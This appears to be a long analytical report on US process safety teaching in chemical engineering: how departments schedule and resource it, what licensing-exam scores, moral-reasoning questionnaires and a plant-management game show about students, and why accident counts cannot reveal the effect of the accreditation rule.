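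A required process safety course is hard to schedule because students need some reactor design and fluid mechanics before they can analyse a plant's hazards, but they also need process safety before they start the design project. Most departments put the course in the fourth year. One teacher whose course came in the final term said the timing made it hard to connect with the project. Another taught third-year students, who were still learning much of the underlying engineering but could use the safety material to make sense of it.

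Required courses also vary in length. Of the 42 departments that gave details in 2023, 62% required three credit hours, the usual size of a full course, but 19% required only one. A teacher whose one-credit class also had to cover health and the environment said it was hard to go into much detail. Courses seem to have become longer since 2014, when 46% of the 26 courses with known credit hours had three and 31% had one.

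In Ford and colleagues' survey, departments that had a required process safety course and also spread the subject across other courses generally expected the deepest understanding from their students, followed by those with only a required course. Those that only spread the subject expected the least and were more likely to expect no understanding of a topic. Departments that did both could be expected to come first, since that approach allows the most teaching time. But the researchers had not expected a gap between the other two groups, because a department that spreads the subject can aim just as high.

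This supports having a required course, but less strongly than it seems to. The answers report expectations, which students may not meet. Departments that create a required course probably also care more about the subject, so the course may be as much a result of high expectations as a cause of them.

The respondents also differed in whether they taught process safety themselves. In departments with only a required course, 19 of 21 did, compared with 12 of 44 in departments that only spread the subject across courses. The others may have been design teachers or undergraduate directors who had only a rough idea of what colleagues expected in six or seven other courses. Some of the gap between the two groups of departments could therefore come from differences in what the respondents knew.

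In all three groups, expectations were highest for identifying and analysing hazards, the skills T2 most needed, and lowest for codes and standards. Among the risk management topics, departments had the highest expectations for past accidents and personal protective equipment. Protective equipment is mainly a matter of personal and laboratory safety, which may be why so many departments felt confident about it.

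On this evidence, a department that can do both should, and about a fifth already do. For a department that has to choose, the survey slightly favours a required course. A stronger recommendation would require a comparison of what students can do.

### How departments use SAChE

SAChE's online courses are free, yet 37% of departments required none of them in 2023. Another 34% required one to five, 20% required six to 15, and 9% required 16 or more. Departments with only a dedicated course relied on them most heavily. Those that only spread the subject across other courses were the most likely to require none, even though SAChE's original purpose was to supply material for ordinary courses. In the 2021 survey of material and energy balances, 7% of courses used a SAChE module, compared with 26% of kinetics courses in 2020.

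Teachers of required courses use several resources together. The share using the CSB's accident videos rose from 68% in 2014 to 89% in 2023, and the share using a textbook rose from 53% to 83%. The share using SAChE courses rose only from 58% to 63%, despite an expensive redesign of the courses between those years. These comparisons are approximate because the 2014 question covered all process safety courses, including electives.

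In their 2024 analysis, Ford and colleagues tested whether departments that require more SAChE courses also expect deeper learning. For each topic, they took the share of departments expecting a given level and subtracted the share among departments that required no SAChE courses. They then averaged the differences over all the topics. The results for the ten process safety topics, in percentage points, were:

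| Level expected | 1–5 courses (27 departments) | 6–15 courses (19 departments) | 16 or more (8 departments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.2 | −4.3 | +1.9 |
| Remember and understand | +2.1 | −6.1 | +0.7 |
| Apply and analyse | +0.6 | +9.4 | +1.8 |
| Evaluate and create | +3.6 | +1.0 | −4.4 |

The clearest difference is in the middle column, where more departments expected students to apply what they knew. But the difference is only 9.4 percentage points, which among 19 departments is fewer than two departments on a typical topic. The heaviest users of SAChE courses expected about the same as departments that required none, though they should have expected the most if the courses raised expectations. Ford and colleagues leave these heaviest users out of their discussion because there were only eight. The link between SAChE and deeper expected learning is weak, and it is unclear which causes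 the other.

Requiring a certificate doesn't guarantee that students do the work. Participants at an AIChE discussion of the survey advised setting deadlines throughout the term and following up with students who fall behind. Ford and colleagues warn that some students will probably submit falsified certificates if they can hand them all in at the end.

### What gets in the way

Lack of time was the most common complaint. Of the roughly 53 departments without a required course, 24 said it was hard to fit process safety into the degree. One was already under pressure to cut about 15 credits. Others said the design project was the natural place for the subject but was already too full. In a 2016 survey of the whole curriculum, one department reported making room by dropping another required course.

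Departments usually deal with limited lecture time by spreading process safety across courses, but this only reduces the problem. According to one respondent, most safety topics are easy to cover at the levels of understanding and application, while evaluation and creation need much more lecture time and commitment. Online SAChE courses move some of the work out of the classroom, but students still need time to do it.

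Many professors also lack industrial experience. Six respondents with required courses described difficulty staffing them, and about 20 other comments concerned the industrial side of the subject. Ford and colleagues used LinkedIn and university web pages to look up the careers of the respondents who taught process safety. Those in departments that only spread the subject across other courses were more likely to have worked in industry, but among respondents who had, those teaching required courses had usually stayed there longer. The first group had only 12 people and online profiles can be incomplete, but the researchers concluded that the concern about industrial experience was justified.

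Even experienced teachers need realistic material. One had trouble finding industrial piping diagrams for HAZOP exercises, and another blamed companies' reluctance to share meaningful examples. A third found that CSB material usually covers failures but not what the company had done well. Companies could cheaply fix part of the problem by releasing drawings of old or altered plants.

Departments already bring in guest speakers and industrial mentors, and CCPS still runs free workshops. These work best for professors who want to learn. Ford and colleagues report comments that professors who have no industrial experience and don't teach a dedicated safety course are often not motivated to study the subject. The AIChE discussion produced several suggestions for reaching them:

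- Appoint one professor as the department's safety champion.
- Hold a summer meeting to check that each course still covers its share of process safety.
- Write down the safety topics that a course is supposed to include, so that a new teacher does not drop them by accident.
- Have a professor who is new to the material teach it alongside someone who knows it.

The written list probably gives the most benefit for the effort. It takes a few hours and directly addresses the main weakness of spreading safety teaching across the degree. Having someone to champion the subject also helps, but the arrangement can collapse when that person leaves.

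Some students are not interested in process safety. One respondent wrote that most students consider it "boring", and another that many will never work in the chemical industry. Teachers at the AIChE discussion had found that students often came back from internships keen to learn about it, because they had seen that their employers took it seriously. Suggestions for interesting other students included talks by recent graduates and exercises on everyday risks such as using a phone while driving. At Missouri University of Science and Technology, students act out a chemical release, with some in a command centre directing others by walkie-talkie.

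Another proposal was to have students inspect professors' research laboratories after training with the university's safety staff. This would probably hold students' attention, but they would mostly learn laboratory safety. A simpler suggestion was to put process safety on the exam, since some students study only what they expect to be tested on. Departments could also use the results to check whether students had reached the level they expected.

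## Do students who are taught process safety make safer decisions?

Two studies of chemical engineering students do not show that teaching process safety makes their decisions safer, because neither compared students who had taken the subject with students who had not. Both examined how students reason about dilemmas in a plant, which is not quite the same as whether they decide safely. In one, students gave more public-spirited answers in a questionnaire than in a simulated plant. In the other, they explained their choices less fully than working engineers did.

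### Five questions on the licensing exam

By graduation, a student may have exam marks, a graded design report and SAChE certificates, which mainly show recall. Each department sets and marks its own exams and projects, so nobody can use those marks to compare departments, or to compare this year's graduates with those of 2010.

The closest thing to a national test is the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) exam, which the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) runs as the first step towards a professional engineer's licence. About 50,000 people take it each year, mostly final-year students and recent graduates, according to *Using the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) Examination as an Outcomes Assessment Tool* (Crawford, Steadman and colleagues, 2026). The chemical engineering version has five questions on safety, health and environment.

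Every January and July, NCEES sends each department its students' average score in each subject, along with the national average. Scores run from 0 to 15, and NCEES adjusts them for difficulty because examinees get different questions. NCEES marks the reports confidential, but the University of Kentucky has posted many of its reports online, so some national safety scores are public.

The oldest scores are of little use. The exam then had only three safety questions, and NCEES reported the percentage of correct answers. Graduates averaged 77% in its *Subject Matter Report by Major and PM Examination* (2011). Students still enrolled averaged 61% in its *Subject Matter Report by Major* (2012) and 75% in the *Subject Matter Report by Major* (2013). Teaching can't have changed that fast, so the swings probably came from the choice of questions.

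The newer scores may be more promising. In autumn 2014, enrolled students averaged 8.7 on safety, the lowest of the 16 subjects in NCEES's *Subject Matter Report by Major and Examination* (2014). In spring 2023 they averaged 9.9, according to the University of Kentucky's *Spring 2023 FE Results* (2023), while the averages in most other subjects had fallen or barely changed.

However, the first group took the exam between July and November, and the second took it in the spring. Most departments that require a process safety course teach it in the fourth year, so many students in the first group would not have finished the course. This difference in timing could explain the entire rise.

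Average scores for people who had already graduated show no trend. They were 9.3 in NCEES (2019), 9.7 in NCEES (2021), 9.5 in NCEES (2022), 9.3 in spring 2023 and 9.6 in the University of Kentucky's *Spring 2024 FE Results* (2024). Evaluators had been applying the hazards clause for years before any of these exams, so the scores would not show an improvement in its first few years.

A clear rise would also have been hard to interpret. Only 736 people took the chemical exam in spring 2023, while universities award more than 8,000 chemical engineering degrees a year, and people who want a licence may not be typical graduates. Some of the five questions may be about pollution rather than safety. Someone could also get every safety question wrong and still pass because, as Crawford and colleagues point out, passing shows average minimum competence across the whole exam, not competence in every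 subject.

The scores are even less reliable for a single department. Two Kentucky graduates averaged 12.8 on safety in spring 2023, and three averaged 6.8 a year later. Crawford and colleagues advise departments to wait for three disappointing results in a row before changing the curriculum. Tennessee Tech has analysed about four years of its subject scores together, which reduces the noise.

### A hurricane heading for the plant

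The Engineering Process Safety Research Instrument (EPSRI) is a questionnaire about moral reasoning. Some papers give the "R" as "Reasoning". According to *Contents Under Pressure*, a University of Connecticut web page, its developers modelled it on earlier tests of moral reasoning and took its scenarios from Chemical Safety Board reports and their own experience.

It has five dilemmas and takes about 45 minutes. *Authentic process safety decisions in an engineering ethics context* (Stransky, Bodnar and colleagues, 2020) describes one of them. The student takes the role of an engineer at a chemical plant in the suburbs of a major city as a severe hurricane approaches. The plant could explode if it floods, but the storm may be weaker than forecast. The student can ask for volunteers to stay and help during the storm, rely on the plant's construction alone, or answer "Can't Decide".

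The student then rates a list of considerations from 1 (no effect on the decision) to 5 (great effect). Each belongs to one of three levels of moral reasoning described by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg:

| Level | Main concern | A consideration in the hurricane dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | One's own interests | Keeping the unit running in a storm can take personal sacrifice |
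| Conventional | Family, friends and colleagues | Employees can get hurt using equipment they don't know |
| Post-conventional | The wider community | Problems at an empty plant could affect the people living nearby |

Each level has four considerations, and a student's score for a level is the average of the four ratings. For example, a student who rates the post-conventional considerations 5, 5, 4 and 5 scores 4.75 for that level. The questionnaire also contains a nonsense consideration, which helps to identify unreliable answers.

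These scores leave out the student's decision. A student who keeps volunteers at the plant can get the same score as one who sends everybody home. The questionnaire suits the researchers' aim of studying how people reach decisions without judging whether the decisions are right. CACHE, an organisation that promotes computing in chemical engineering education, describes it as valid and reliable for measuring final-year students' moral reasoning. But a student can do well on it without understanding why a flood might make a chemical plant explode.

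### Fifteen days in charge

The same researchers worked with the company Filament Games to create *Contents Under Pressure*, a game in which the player manages a chemical plant for 15 simulated days. The last few days include a hurricane. The story draws on the questionnaire's hurricane dilemma and on the 2017 fire at the Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas, which started after Hurricane Harvey flooded the plant.

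Each simulated day takes about ten minutes and has about 20 decisions, from who should mop the floor to how to respond to a chemical leak. The player chooses between two answers for each decision. In one, an employee finds a minor leak, and the player can either ignore it and keep production going or spend time documenting it. The characters include three subordinates, a plant manager, a safety supervisor and the player's adopted daughter.

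The player has limited time each day and must keep up three scores, for safety, productivity and reputation. If one falls to −100, the player loses points and the score goes back up to −50. From time to time the player rates how relevant a consideration is on a five-point scale, in response to questions worded much like the questionnaire's.

The game can include pressures that a questionnaire can only describe. An engineer in a plant might have to deal with a leak after 15 trivial requests, while a manager waits for a production report, and without being told that this is the decision about ethics.

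### Different answers on paper and in the game

In autumn 2019, 148 final-year students at three universities completed the questionnaire and then played the game as homework over three weeks. Stransky and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings. They used only the hurricane dilemma from the questionnaire, because it was closest to the game's story. They also compared three individual questions that had nearly the same wording in both:

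| Level | All questions: paper | All questions: game | Matched question: paper | Matched question: game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 3.66 | 3.88 | 4.12 | 4.10 |
| Conventional | 3.91 | 4.13 | 4.74 | 4.29 |
| Post-conventional | 4.64 | 4.28 | 4.78 | 4.08 |

On paper, students rated the wider community much higher than anything else. In the game, they rated it lower and their own interests a little higher. Across all questions, the gap between these two ratings shrank from 0.98 to 0.40.

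Stransky and colleagues measured the size of each change with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The fall in post-conventional ratings was 0.84 across all questions and 1.30 on the matched question. The rise in pre-conventional ratings was 0.37 across all questions, but these ratings barely changed on the matched one.

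The researchers' explanation is that students recognise a questionnaire like this as an ethics exercise and answer as they think they should. Psychologists have found that people often predict they will act ethically, then fail to notice the ethical side of a decision when they have to make it. Students may have been less inclined to give the expected answer in the game, where they also had the manager and the clock to think about.

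This is plausible, but the study has several weaknesses. All the students completed the questionnaire before the game, so some of the change could come from having seen the dilemma before or from getting tired of rating things. The game had 62 prompts across the three levels, and students saw different ones depending on their choices. Only 37 of the 148 students answered the matched post-conventional question in the game, and they may not have been typical. The conventional ratings rose for all questions taken together but fell on the matched question, so the result for that level depends on which questions are compared. The researchers disclose that they and their universities own the game jointly with Filament and could profit from it.

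Both sets of numbers are ratings of what mattered to students, so they don't show that students behaved worse in the game than they had said on paper they would.

*Exploring Engineering Students' Decision Making Priorities in a Digital Plant Environment* (Stransky, Bodnar and colleagues, 2022), a later study, did look at what players chose. It followed the scores of 82 final-year students from four departments, leaving out students who had replayed days because they knew what was coming. No student's safety score fell below −20, and every student's reached the maximum of 100 at some point, but 65 of the 82 (79%) let productivity fall to −100 at least once.

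Students therefore put safety first in the game, but doing so is easier there than in a real plant. When the player moves the mouse over an answer, icons flash to show which scores it will affect, so the player can see that safety is at stake before choosing. A player who lets production collapse loses some points, whereas a real manager might lose their job.

The flashing icons and scores probably affect students' choices a good deal. In *Criteria Conundrum*, a pilot study, three students played the game and then discussed their choices in interviews. All three said the feedback had been critical to their decisions. Some also thought their conduct in the game was closer to what they would do in real life than their answers in an earlier interview. Stransky, Ritz and colleagues ran a similar pilot with five students, reported in *MIND THE GAP! …between engineers' process safety beliefs and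 behaviors*, and worried that the scores might have influenced what players later said about their priorities.

The game warns players about storms in advance, and most of the productivity failures came in the days around them, when students moved employees from routine work to jobs such as laying sandbags. It is encouraging that students seem willing to give up production when they know danger is coming, but T2's owners had no such warning that their reactor could explode.

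### Does the game change how students reason?

*A retrospective analysis on the impacts of an immersive digital environment* (Stransky, Bassett and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a test of teaching. It compares a first cohort of 109 students, who had conventional process safety teaching, with a second cohort of 181, who also had the game. Both cohorts took the questionnaire before and after, and the researchers found that the game had a statistically significant effect on students' reasoning about process safety.

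Chance alone is unlikely to explain a statistically significant effect, but the effect may still be small. With groups of this size, a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations would usually be significant in a simple comparison, and that is small by the usual convention.

The cohorts could also have differed in other ways, because the researchers looked back at two existing groups and did not assign students to them at random. One cohort might have had a better teacher, more internships, or a major accident in the news that term.

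The choice of test is a bigger problem. The game was based on one of the questionnaire's dilemmas, so the second cohort spent 15 simulated days on a story closely related to one of the questions before answering it again. A change in their answers might not carry over to a different dilemma, let alone a real plant.

It is also unclear which changes would count as improvements. Stransky and colleagues wrote in their 2020 paper that the game was not meant to increase or reduce any particular form of moral reasoning. They wanted students to see how complicated process safety decisions are and to notice where their conduct differed from their predictions. A higher or lower score on the questionnaire can't show whether students did either.

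A fairer study would divide one class at random. Half would play the game before the second test and half afterwards, so everyone would eventually play. The test would use dilemmas unrelated to hurricanes.

### Students and working engineers

In *Process Safety Judgments*, Butler-Morton and Bodnar (2026) compared students with practitioners by interviewing both groups using the same five scenarios. In one, an employee has been badly burned while working on unfamiliar equipment, and the head of the plant asks how the manager is dealing with it. Answering as the manager, the participant can say that they are following protocol and have reports to complete, or that they are giving the employee as much time as she needs.

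The researchers sorted the explanations into three groups. In the first, participants could give no clear reason or just followed a rule. In the second, they put one factor ahead of others, such as safety ahead of profit. In the third, they saw a solution without making such a trade-off and drew on experience to support it.

Of the students' answers, 35.7% fell into the first group and 19.6% into the third. For practitioners, the figures were 8.3% and 52.8%. Students often chose answers by their tone. One thought the first answer about Emily sounded harsh and the second too soft. An expert engineer pointed out that if everyone had followed the protocol and Emily still got burned, the protocol might be at fault and somebody should review it. This is a much better answer because a review could prevent another injury.

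The sample was small. The paper's abstract lists 17 practitioners and 11 students, but the analysis covers 15 and 12. One participant whom the researchers had recruited as a practitioner turned out to be a student on a work placement. Reclassifying that person explains the additional student but only one of the two practitioners missing from the analysis.

The results also look less tidy when broken down by experience:

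| Group | People | Answers | No clear reason, or followed a rule | Drew on experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students without a placement | 6 | 27 | 33% | 15% |
| Students with a placement | 6 | 29 | 38% | 24% |
| Practitioners, "competent" | 4 | 17 | 6% | 65% |
| Practitioners, "proficient" | 3 | 15 | 33% | 27% |
| Practitioners, "expert" | 8 | 40 | 0% | 58% |

The competent practitioners had worked in process safety for less than three years, yet they drew on experience more often than the experts. The proficient practitioners, who had more experience, did little better than students. That group had only three people, so one or two who gave short answers could explain the result. Butler-Morton and Bodnar suspect that these engineers had reasons they didn't bother to explain, which could also be true of some students.

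Part of the gap between students and practitioners comes from how the categories are defined. The third group includes answers that rely on previous experience, and students have less experience. A student who reasoned carefully from first principles might be placed in the second group.

The scenarios are mostly about managing people, such as whether to have lunch with an employee, extend a deadline for a report, or help someone with overtime sheets. The one closest to process safety is about whether to keep pushing production through the night after two employees have been injured. A 21-year-old who has never managed anyone will probably find these situations awkward, but might still be good at spotting a missing relief valve. The study gives fairly good evidence that new graduates are unprepared for some of the conversations they will have at work, but almost none about their technical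 knowledge.

### What case studies leave out

Accident case studies are among the most common ways to teach process safety, but these researchers think case studies teach judgement badly. A student usually gets the whole story at once, including how it ends. Hindsight bias then makes the warning signs look obvious, and the student concludes that they would have acted differently.

Anyone who reads about Batch 5 at T2 already knows that Batch 175 exploded, so the overheating looks like an unmistakable warning. At the time, the owners saw a new process with early problems that they seemed to be solving.

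Butler-Morton and Bodnar also argue that case studies make safety look like an easy choice. Production and cost appear in them mainly as reasons somebody did the wrong thing. Students learn to answer "safety first", and some say they cannot imagine choosing otherwise. At work, they will have to keep people safe while meeting deadlines and staying on good terms with colleagues, and the risky option will rarely look like a choice against safety.

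In 2012, managers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, kept the plant running while workers tried to repair a pipe they knew was leaking, and the leak became a fireball. In 2013, an explosion at the Williams Olefins plant in Louisiana killed two people and injured 167 after the plant had changed its equipment without the usual safety review. Stransky and colleagues suggest that the engineers may have seen their decisions as being about time and money, not safety.

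Teachers could fix much of the hindsight problem without a game. They could give students T2's records for the first five batches, ask what the company should do next, and have them commit to an answer before seeing the records for the next few batches. Students would also need to know that the company was short of money and that investors were waiting for news. Some would probably decide to carry on, and they would learn more from making that decision than from reading that T2 should have stopped.

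Case studies can also be too narrow. Stransky and colleagues give the example of an assignment in which students read about an undersized relief vent and then calculate the right size. The students learn one useful calculation, but they don't have to identify the problem themselves.

### Spotting the hazard comes first

A good reply to the critics of technical teaching is that engineers can't weigh a hazard against production if they don't know it exists. Chevron's managers knew about their leak, but the chemical engineer at T2 didn't know that his reactor could explode. Practice in standing up to a manager would not have helped him, since nobody was asking him to ignore a danger he had recognised.

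The two kinds of teaching therefore address different accidents. A department short of time should probably prioritize technical hazards, because universities are well placed to teach chemistry, while employers are better placed to teach how to run a team. But students also need some practice in acting on the hazards they find, and a staged case study can teach them to do both.

The game and the interviews don't test whether students can find a hazard for themselves. Students are told at the start of the hurricane dilemma that the plant could explode, and in the game an employee reports the leak. A test of hazard recognition would have to give students an unfamiliar process and ask them to work out what could go wrong.

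Such a test would not be hard to run. A department could randomly assign half of a class to study reactive hazards early in the term and the other half to study another topic first. Before the second group studied reactive hazards, all the students would review a recipe and a piping diagram for a process like T2's, with a solvent that reacts dangerously just above the working temperature. Markers who didn't know which group each student was in would record which students asked what happens when the cooling fails and which asked for a laboratory test at higher temperatures.

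The department could then delay the catch-up lessons and repeat the exercise six months later with different chemicals, to see whether the early group still did better. It should present the task as an ordinary design review, so that nothing prompts students to look for hazards.

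## Have practising engineers become more competent, and are plants safer?

Nobody knows. No study appears to have compared the competence of engineers who graduated before and after ABET's hazards clause, and the US has far too few accidents to reveal any effect that teaching could plausibly have. The closest evidence comes from an earlier ABET reform, after which graduates rated their own abilities higher but employers noticed much less improvement.

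### What engineers remember studying

In 2021, AIChE's magazine asked its readers how much process safety education they had received as undergraduates. According to Ford and colleagues, 40% said none, 37% less than one semester, 14% one semester and 3% two semesters or more.

The magazine also reported that 77% of readers thought their process safety education had been inadequate. AIChE presents this figure as the answer to a separate question, with its own chart, although it equals the sum of the 40% and 37% groups. The readers who were dissatisfied probably overlap a good deal with those two groups, but someone who had a few good lectures could consider them adequate, while someone who had a whole semester could still want more.

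AIChE's article doesn't give the number of replies. It also doesn't split the results by year of graduation, so the poll can't show whether recent graduates learned more than older ones. The overall figures would have looked poor even if the ABET rule had worked perfectly. If readers' careers last about 40 years, the classes of 2013 to 2021 made up only nine of the 40 classes at work, and most of the others graduated when few departments required the subject. A repeat of the poll would be much more useful if AIChE asked readers when they graduated.

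### What British engineers say about competence

Conlin and Nicholls reviewed how chemical engineers become competent in process safety over a whole career. They used the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of competence as the ability to put skills and knowledge into practice to do a job effectively and efficiently "to an established standard". By this definition, even AIChE's Process Safety Fundamentals certificate, which requires engineers to complete 24 SAChE courses, does not prove competence.

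Ninety-four percent of the IChemE members who answered the review's survey accepted the definition. But only 45% agreed that the process safety standard for their stage of career was clearly defined, and 55% disagreed. Not knowing what standard to aim for was also one of the most common barriers to competence that members reported.

The survey had 492 respondents, about 1.5% of IChemE's membership, and people who care about process safety were probably more likely to reply. It provides very little evidence about new graduates, because 83% of respondents were in mid or late career. Only 26 described themselves as early-career engineers, and 14 were students.

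Members' ratings of the importance of 18 process safety competencies suggest a problem with letting employers decide what universities teach. Hazard identification ranked first, but understanding chemical reaction hazards, the knowledge T2 most lacked, ranked 13th. The ratings closely followed what members had used in the previous six months, and Conlin and Nicholls suspected that recent experience had influenced them. The low rating is understandable, since most engineers don't run reactors like T2's. But an engineer may need to recognise a runaway reaction only once in a career, and ratings based on everyday needs will understate the importance of knowing how.

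The evidence on recent graduates comes mainly from a 45-minute discussion at an IChemE conference and conversations afterwards. Students and recent graduates said they had developed limited competence during their degrees and had gained most of their competence on placements or in their first jobs. The reviewers didn't test their competence or report how many held this view.

A process engineer studying for a master's degree complained to the review that Imperial College London's undergraduate course listed only one module on process safety out of 49, and University College London's only one out of 36. The engineer acknowledged that this count misses any safety taught in other modules.

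These complaints come from a country whose accredited degrees have more detailed process safety outcomes than American ones, so detailed outcomes evidently don't guarantee that graduates feel prepared. Some of the dissatisfaction may be unavoidable, since new engineers compare what they learned at university with the demands of a particular plant.

Besides embedding the IChemE Safety Centre's learning outcomes in degrees, Conlin and Nicholls made several recommendations for undergraduates:

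- IChemE should give accredited universities the materials from its professional course, Fundamentals of Process Safety.
- Students should get practical experience at an industrial training site, perhaps through a summer school. Civil engineering has a similar scheme called Constructionarium.
- More IChemE members should help with teaching and provide placements.
- IChemE should expand its university workshops, in which volunteers from industry talk about their careers and help students carry out a HAZOP.

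The practical training is probably the most valuable of these. Placements have become scarcer in Britain since students began paying tuition fees, which universities usually still charge during a placement year. Four-year taught master's degrees have also made a fifth year less attractive. A summer school could give some practice to students who can't find a placement. Universities also seem willing to accept help. All 12 departments that answered a short survey said they would welcome IChemE seminars, although 19 others didn't reply.

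### The nearest test of an accreditation rule

In 1996 ABET adopted Engineering Criteria 2000 (EC2000), its biggest rule change in decades. Earlier criteria prescribed what engineering departments taught, whereas EC2000 listed 11 outcomes for students, such as communicating well and designing a system to meet a need, and required departments to assess whether students achieved them.

ABET later commissioned Lisa Lattuca, Patrick Terenzini and Fredricks Volkwein of Pennsylvania State University to find out whether the reform had worked. Indiana University's *Program Review and Assessment Committee* (2006) reproduces their summary. The study covered about 200 programs at 40 institutions in seven disciplines, including chemical engineering.

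The researchers surveyed 4,330 members of the class of 2004 and about 5,400 people who had graduated from the same institutions in 1994. Both groups rated their abilities at graduation on a five-point scale. The researchers then adjusted the results for differences in the graduates' backgrounds and institutions.

The class of 2004 rated itself higher than the 1994 group did on all nine scales. The average difference was 0.36 standard deviations, which puts a typical 2004 graduate at about the 64th percentile of the 1994 group. The largest difference, 0.80, was in awareness of societal and global issues, and the smallest, 0.07, was in applying mathematics and science. The researchers welcomed the small gain because some professors had feared that teaching teamwork and ethics would crowd out technical subjects.

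However, the 1994 graduates were rating themselves from memory after a decade of work. They may have learned on the job how much they hadn't known at graduation, and the class of 2004 had not yet had that experience. This could produce a gap between the groups' ratings even if their abilities had been the same. The researchers cite evidence that self-ratings correlate fairly well with test scores, at about 0.5 to 0.7, but this doesn't correct for the difference in hindsight. They also wanted to compare scores on the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, but couldn't get permission to use them.

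The study also surveyed 1,622 employers, who were less impressed. They reported modest improvements in teamwork, communication and the ability to learn, no change in mathematics, science and technical skills, and a slight decline in problem-solving. They also thought graduates had become somewhat worse at understanding the organisational, cultural and environmental context of their work, which overlaps with the area where graduates reported their largest gain. The employers were relying on memory too, and may have had something different in mind from the graduates, but the disagreement is a good reason not to judge process safety teaching by graduates' confidence alone.

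*Measuring the Impact of Professional Accreditation on Student Experiences and Learning Outcomes* (Volkwein, Lattuca and colleagues, 2007) used the timing of accreditation reviews as a further test. Programs due for review between 1998 and 2000 could choose the old rules and postpone their first EC2000 review for six years, and 48 programs in the sample did so. The researchers expected these programs to be behind the others in 2004, when most of them had still not been reviewed under EC2000.

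The researchers compared students' experiences and abilities between programs with different review dates. Of the 51 comparisons, 45 showed no significant difference, and three of the other six favoured the programs that had postponed their review. Those programs had started out weaker, with the lowest averages on 14 of 17 measures for the class of 1994.

Volkwein and colleagues concluded that all the programs knew an EC2000 review was coming and had begun to prepare. That is plausible, but the results would look much the same if engineering education had been improving everywhere for other reasons. The researchers accept that EC2000 was only one influence, along with professors' own initiatives, outside funding and feedback from employers. Of the program heads they asked, 70% said ABET had at least a moderate influence on changes to the curriculum, and 78% said the same of industry.

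This result makes review dates less useful for testing the effect of the hazards clause, because departments may have prepared for the clause in the same way.

The evidence on process safety is much thinner than the evidence on EC2000:

| | EC2000 | Hazards clause |
|---|---|---|
| What departments had to do | Assess students against 11 outcomes | Include process hazards in the curriculum |
| Graduates from before the change | Survey of about 5,400 | No comparable survey |
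| Graduates from after the change | Survey of 4,330 | Licensing exam averages and small studies of students |
| Employers | Survey of 1,622 | Complaints from companies that advise CCPS |
| Programs with early and late reviews | Compared in 2004 | No comparison |

The EC2000 study makes it more believable that accreditation can improve graduates, but it doesn't show that the seven-word clause on hazards did. EC2000 affected the whole degree and made departments measure the results, while the hazards clause does neither. The clause could still have had a large effect on process safety in departments that had taught almost none.

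Researchers could still survey the classes of 2010 and 2020 about process safety. They should also give both groups a practical test, because hindsight would again affect the older engineers' survey answers. The test would measure present competence, so the researchers would have to allow for the older group's extra experience.

### Two accident counts that disagree

Recent US figures on chemical accidents show opposite trends. Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* describes an analysis by the nonprofit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility of reports to the Chemical Safety Board. Accidents rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025, and those that injured or killed somebody rose from 60 to 89.

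The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the same outlet that accidents under its Risk Management Program had fallen significantly between 2014 and 2023. The program covers about 12,000 facilities that use certain hazardous substances. Both claims could be true, because the two counts cover different years and different sets of plants.

Neither the Chemical Safety Board's reports nor EPA's analysis shows what happened both before and after the hazards clause. The Board's reports go back only to April 2020, and the decade that EPA analysed starts in 2014, when evaluators were already applying the clause.

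The total number of accidents is also small. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026), from an advocacy group that opposes EPA's plans to relax its risk management rules, cites 335 accidents with effects outside the plant between 2014 and 2023. Such accidents make up about 27% of those that companies must report under the rules, which implies a total of about 1,240 over the decade, or 124 a year. In 2023 there were 81 reportable accidents, about a third below that average.

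EPA argues that the decline shows companies already had successful prevention programs before it tightened its rules in 2024. Jeff Ruch, a lawyer at PEER, replied that EPA had no data to support this explanation and that the previous administration had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Ruch blames ageing plants for the growing risk.

In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), EPA proposed removing burdens where it had no specific data showing that the requirements had reduced accidents or would do so. Many of the requirements date only from 2024, so the lack of data isn't surprising. But if EPA finds it hard to measure the effect of rules that apply directly to plants, the effect of a university course will be much harder to find in the same accident counts.

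### How many accidents would it take?

Suppose that 30% of engineers studied under the hazards clause and that they make 20% fewer mistakes as a result. Suppose also that engineers' knowledge matters in half of all accidents. The expected reduction in accidents is:

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.03, or 3%

A fall of 3% would be worth having, but chance could easily hide it. If accidents happen independently, the standard deviation of a count is about the square root of the count. With *N* accidents in one period and 0.97*N* in an equally long later period, the difference is 0.03*N*, and its standard deviation is √(1.97*N*). To be statistically significant at the 5% level, the difference has to be at least 1.96 times its standard deviation:

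0.03*N* ≥ 1.96 × √(1.97*N*)

This gives an *N* of about 8,400, so researchers would need roughly 8,500 accidents in each period. Even with that many, they would detect the improvement only about half the time, because random variation could make the observed fall smaller than 3%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 17,000 in each period.

At 124 accidents a year, recording 8,500 would take almost 70 years. The study would need that much data from both before and after the clause, with no other important changes in the industry. Comparing two decades with about 1,240 accidents each would give an even chance of detecting a fall of about 8%, which is well over twice the expected effect.

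The assumption that 30% of engineers studied under the clause is rough but reasonable. If careers last 40 years and classes have stayed the same size, the 14 classes from 2013 to 2026 make up 14/40, or 35%, of the workforce. At the 2022 rate of at least 8,697 degrees a year, those classes would contain about 122,000 graduates, but there is no reliable workforce total to compare this with, and many graduates take jobs outside chemical plants.

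Some departments didn't have their first review under the clause until 2017–18. Counting only classes from 2018 onwards gives 9/40, or about 22%. If earlier classes were smaller, both shares would be somewhat higher.

However, many of these graduates would have learned about hazards without the clause. If only a third of them learned more because of it, the expected reduction in accidents falls to 1%. A comparison would then need about 76,000 accidents in each period to have an even chance of detecting that reduction.

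Graduates also take time to reach positions where they can make important decisions. IChemE's chartered members with a four-year master's degree took an average of 7.8 years after graduation to become chartered. If American careers develop at a similar pace, the class of 2013 would have reached that level around 2021, near the end of the decade EPA studied.

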